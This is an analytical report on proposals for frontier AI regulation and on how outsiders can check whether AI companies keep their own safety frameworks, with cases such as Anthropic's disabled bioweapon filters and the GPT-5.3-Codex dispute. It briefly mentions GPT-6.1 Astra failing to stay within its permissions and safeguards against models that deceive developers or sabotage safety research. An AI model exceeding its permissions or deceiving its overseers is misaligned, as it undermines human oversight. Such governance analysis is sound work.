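On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that authorities could then block releases that pose unacceptable risks, and could block training or deployment if a model reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

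The licences in this outline are for testers. The model itself would also need something like a licence if the company had to wait for the authority's approval before launching it. If the authority had only a veto, the company could launch the model after the tests unless the authority objected. A short-staffed authority would let dangerous models through under a veto rule and delay harmless ones under an approval rule, so a law would need to specify which rule applies and set a deadline for the decision.

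Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also thinks a company that complies should remain liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Companies would then still have a reason to look for dangers that the official tests don't cover.

Trump has warned that strict rules could slow the United States and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Amodei proposes tightening export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and cutting off remote access to data centres from China, so that American companies can be more careful without letting China catch up. This depends on the controls staying effective for as long as the rules are in force.

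Representative Greg Casar argues that slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). A ban would remove the need to judge each release, but someone would still have to decide which models are too powerful, probably using the same uncertain tests.

Critics also worry that testing requirements favour companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which can pay for testing more easily than new competitors and may have more influence over the standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei's first essay that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. These concerns are a good reason to keep companies from writing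 the rules, but a weaker reason to reject government testing, which would take some of the decision away from them.

thezvi's objection is more practical. He supports mandatory risk reports and tests but doubts that they would have teeth, because he can't see how to specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. SB 53 has the same weakness, since the state can check that a report exists much more easily than it can check whether the reasoning is any good. A power to block a release would help only if the officials who held it also had people able to tell the difference.

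### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules. In September Lehane called for common testing, independent assessment and clear incident reporting, but only for the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable models. He didn't want these rules to be used to restrict open weights. Until Congress acts, OpenAI supports similar state laws that together could become a national baseline, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

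On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, which society could relax as safety methods improve. They presented both as principles for shared industry standards, so it isn't clear that any official would have to approve a model.

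The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely options. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations.

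A company can measure perplexity cheaply and often, without experts or a laboratory. But two developers' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and adjust for the different ways their models split it into pieces. Later training and better tools can also make a model much more capable at cyberattacks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A low perplexity does not show whether a model stays within its permissions, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed to do so. OpenAI seems aware of some of this, since it wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

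OpenAI argues for common standards so that careful developers don't lose ground to careless ones. It says its pause in September had a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules. With a voluntary standard, OpenAI would know what its rivals had promised, but it would still need someone with access to their records, and the power to act on them, to know whether they had kept their promises.

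## Checking whether companies follow their own procedures

Few people outside a company can see the records that would show whether it followed its own procedure. Outsiders can read its policies, its system cards and its accounts of the mistakes it chooses to disclose, and journalists or former employees sometimes reveal information it did not publish. Outsiders can learn quite a lot by comparing the wording and dates of these sources, but rarely enough to prove a breach.

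### What an outsider can compare

A company may have changed its policy since it released a model, so a reader should find the version in force at launch and compare it with the one before. On 14 May 2025, for example, Anthropic revised the security standard for its ASL-3 level. Among the threats the standard had to protect against, the old version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Anyone judging whether Opus 4 met the standard needs to know that the standard had just become easier to meet, although Anthropic called the revision minor and may have been right.

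A more important change came in May 2026, when Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic judged that its models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to conclude that they met the threshold. Anthropic explained that the new wording better tracks the danger it is worried about. It disclosed the change in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on policy changes since the previous report, but someone who read only the verdict would miss it.

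Dates are easier to check. The reader needs the day outsiders could first use the model, whatever the company called that release, and the day the system card appeared. Saving a copy of the card also helps, because companies revise these documents. OpenAI changed Astra's card six days after release.

The reader can then list every test the policy promises and look for each one in the card. A company may have a good reason for leaving out a test, since OpenAI drops tests that models have outgrown, but the card should give that reason. Some promises have deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives a February goal to match or beat, by 1 January 2027, all its bug bounty participants at finding ways past its biological and chemical filters. Anthropic reports that it met the goal early, on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between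 April and September, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

Companies' own verdicts are also worth reading alongside any outside review. The reviewers in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had access to non-public material and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. This finding is about the quality of the argument, so Anthropic could have received it even if it had followed every step of its procedure.

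It is hardest to find out who knew what, and when. For a disputed release, a reader would want to know when the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) received the test results, whether the launch date was fixed by then, and who told the board about any objection. OpenAI published such a timeline for the Hugging Face incident, but system cards do not normally include one.

### Scores for the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with the four areas weighted equally. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions, 50 per cent for a moderately detailed provision with important gaps, and 100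 per cent for an exemplary one.

The median overall score was 18 per cent, partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent in governance, where the median was 20 per cent. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by adopting each other's best provisions.

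Companies lose marks for vague wording, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise that it "may consider" something. They also lose marks for leaving out roles or checks that are standard in older industries. Of the twelve companies, eight scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk, seven scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic's agreement with METR in October 2026 goes further than any of the scored documents did.

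Stelling and colleagues also tracked two companies that rewrote their frameworks during the study. xAI removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and instead said it "may" give outside testers unredacted publications. Google DeepMind previously named three internal councils in its governance process but now refers to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified the changes. Their practices may not have changed, but outsiders can no longer hold them to some of the original wording.

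The table lists these scores beside the latest grades from the *AI Safety Index*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published in July 2026.

| Company | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | AI Safety Index (score out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ (1.32) |
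| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F (0.65) |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | Not graded |

The framework scores assess what companies wrote, so a company can get a good mark for a threshold that is far too high or a promise it later breaks. OpenAI received 90 per cent for having the SAG as an advisory committee, although the chief executive can overrule it. The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so its score for Anthropic includes credit for rules that no longer apply. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, contributed to G42's framework, which came second on governance. It discloses this and publishes its reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring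 was generous.

### Scores for conduct

The Index comes closer to scoring what companies do. It uses 37 indicators in six areas. Some of the indicators are about conduct, such as which tests a company ran on its current models, how it responded to serious incidents and how it has treated whistleblowers. Seven experts read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they know, and the Institute averaged the grades. The Index also grades Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (both D−) and DeepSeek and Mistral (both F), none of which has published a framework.

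OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing of the model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The panel's first recommendation to OpenAI was to remove the leadership's power to override the SAG. The panel also found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

But the Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it and assumes that official statements are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The experts chose their own weights, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed. Small differences between grades therefore mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the Institute's table and a C+ in its text. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so whether its grade fell depends on the rounding. The evidence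 also stops on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and most of the year's pauses.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that sixteen companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little above half. Eleven companies scored zero on securing model weights, meaning that the researchers found no public evidence that they had kept that commitment. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a zero doesn't show that a company left its weights unprotected.

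### Approvals, tests and system cards that came late

In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article was published, it confirmed that the test had used GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. The public learned that Microsoft had skipped the board's review more than a year after the test, and only because a former employee spoke.

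The report about shortened testing is weaker evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, but it did not publish a schedule that would confirm or refute the report. Even if the report is correct, it doesn't show a breach, because the Preparedness Framework sets no minimum time for testing.

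Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to users in late March 2025 and published the first version of the model's safety report about three weeks later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes that version as light on details. Google explained the delay by saying the model was still an experimental release. This is a poor reason, since an experimental model can do the same harm as a finished one if the same people can use it.

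xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although Stelling and colleagues note that its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied to critics that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a card in August. The missing card is established. It is less clear that xAI broke a binding promise, because its framework was still a draft in July. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cybersecurity. The final version, which came out in August, no longer had them.

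### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before it reached the one below, so it would define ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the capabilities that the company expected to require ASL-4, such as substantially helping a state's weapons programme. Anthropic promised more information about the ASL-4 protections "in a future update".

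Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels work. It also said that it can't change the policy without board approval. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that the policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was getting close to that level, and that these were still missing.

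Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, because it had already removed its promise to specify the next set of protections before it had an ASL-3 model. But it had made that promise to avoid having to invent the protections under pressure, and it still had not specified them by the time it had such a model. The main page on the policy's history did not mention the removal, and readers could find it only in a linked document showing the edits.

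### What Anthropic reported about itself

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy during the first year:

- it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline;
- it replaced some of the tests of autonomy named in the policy, without updating the policy;
- some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers;
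- in one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the safety buffer the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four cases had posed minimal risk. In three of them, its remedy included changing the policy, for instance by extending the interval between tests to six months. That can be sensible when a rule is badly written, but a company that relaxes each rule it misses will improve its compliance record without changing its practices.

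The disclosure of August 2026 was far more serious. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious traffic without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside suppliers had vetted the contractors, often poorly.

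Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from testers trying to break the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the testers' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search could still have missed misuse, because staff read only transcripts the model had flagged. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real risk, but wrote that it now believed there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

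The gap already existed in February, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk as very low. It corrected the rating to low in August. For six months, an outsider who trusted the February report would have relied on an assessment that overlooked one of the ways people accessed the models. An independent reviewer might have asked about the contractors, but Williams and Freund explain that the policy requires outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic itself deems the report significantly redacted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested a review of the August report, but had not done so when The Next Web wrote about it.

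We know all of this because Anthropic admitted it. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Some other companies probably had such a gap too and either haven't looked for it or haven't told anyone, though Anthropic may have been the only one.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, five weeks after California's SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to break its own framework. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this designation required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had launched without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

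OpenAI replied that it had not needed the safeguards. In its reading, they are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card. Its tests and its experts, including the SAG, had found no long-range autonomy in the model. But OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

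Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing long tasks alone. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI treated the model as High, did not consider the extra safeguards necessary, and explained the exemption in the card for the first model to benefit from it. The claim that this broke the framework, and therefore the law, is unproven. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project's last argument is the most persuasive, because it holds even if OpenAI read its own rule correctly. A company that interprets a rule on launch day has a strong incentive to choose the interpretation that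 allows the launch.

### Evidence that the procedures bind

In 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and twice paused training, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, so they are good evidence that both companies will sometimes stop. They are weaker evidence that the companies stop because of their written procedures, because GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on behaviour for which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold, and Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its commitment to do so.

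Claude Opus 4 is a better example of a rule affecting a company's decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it couldn't rule this out, and Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections on that basis. OpenAI was similarly cautious about Astra's cyber capability. The public record contains no case in which a company's leaders wanted to release a model but held it back because a written rule forbade the release.

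### Why the cases do not give a rate

Suppose two companies each review 50 releases. The first departs from its policy twice and reports both cases. The second departs ten times, and a journalist finds out about one. The rate of known departures is 4 per cent for the first company and 2 per cent for the second, although the second broke its rules five times as often.

Real figures would be worse, because companies don't publish how many releases they review either. They also don't publish how often reviewers object, or how often an objection changes or stops a release, although Rosenbacke and colleagues asked for such numbers. If the SAG sent a model back for a week of extra tests before OpenAI launched it, outsiders would probably never hear about it, so the known successes are as incomplete as the known failures. The cases also differ too much to add up, since a test that finished three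 days late and eleven months without filters would each count as one departure.

Anthropic appears often in this section partly because it publishes more about its own mistakes than other companies do. Ranking companies by the number of known departures from their own procedures will penalise the ones that disclose them.

### A checklist for one release

Readers can answer the questions below using only public documents. The answers given here are for GPT-5.3-Codex and come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), its launch announcement *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), and its replies to Nolan.

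| Question | Answer for GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|
| Which version of the policy applied at launch? | The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 |
| Was the system card out by launch day? | Yes, the card and the announcement are both dated 5 February 2026 |
| Which thresholds did the company treat the model as crossing? | High in biology and in cybersecurity, but not in AI self-improvement |
| Did it apply every safeguard the policy requires at those levels? | In biology, OpenAI says it used the same safeguards as for other GPT-5 models; in cybersecurity, this is the disputed point |
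| Did it reinterpret or change a rule at launch? | Yes, it explained the condition about autonomy in the card |
| How good is the evidence for any exemption? | Proxy tests and expert judgement, with no definitive test |
| Who reviewed the release, and who approved it? | The SAG supported the finding on autonomy; OpenAI's reply does not name who approved the launch |
| Has an authority or outside reviewer settled any dispute? | Not publicly, by early December 2026 |

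Based on these answers, OpenAI published on time and was open about its classification, but an outsider can't confirm that it applied every safeguard its framework required. When time is short, the fifth question is the best one to start with, because if a rule's meaning changes on launch day, the disputed part of the decision usually concerns that rule. For this model, a reader could have found the change in the system card on the day of release.
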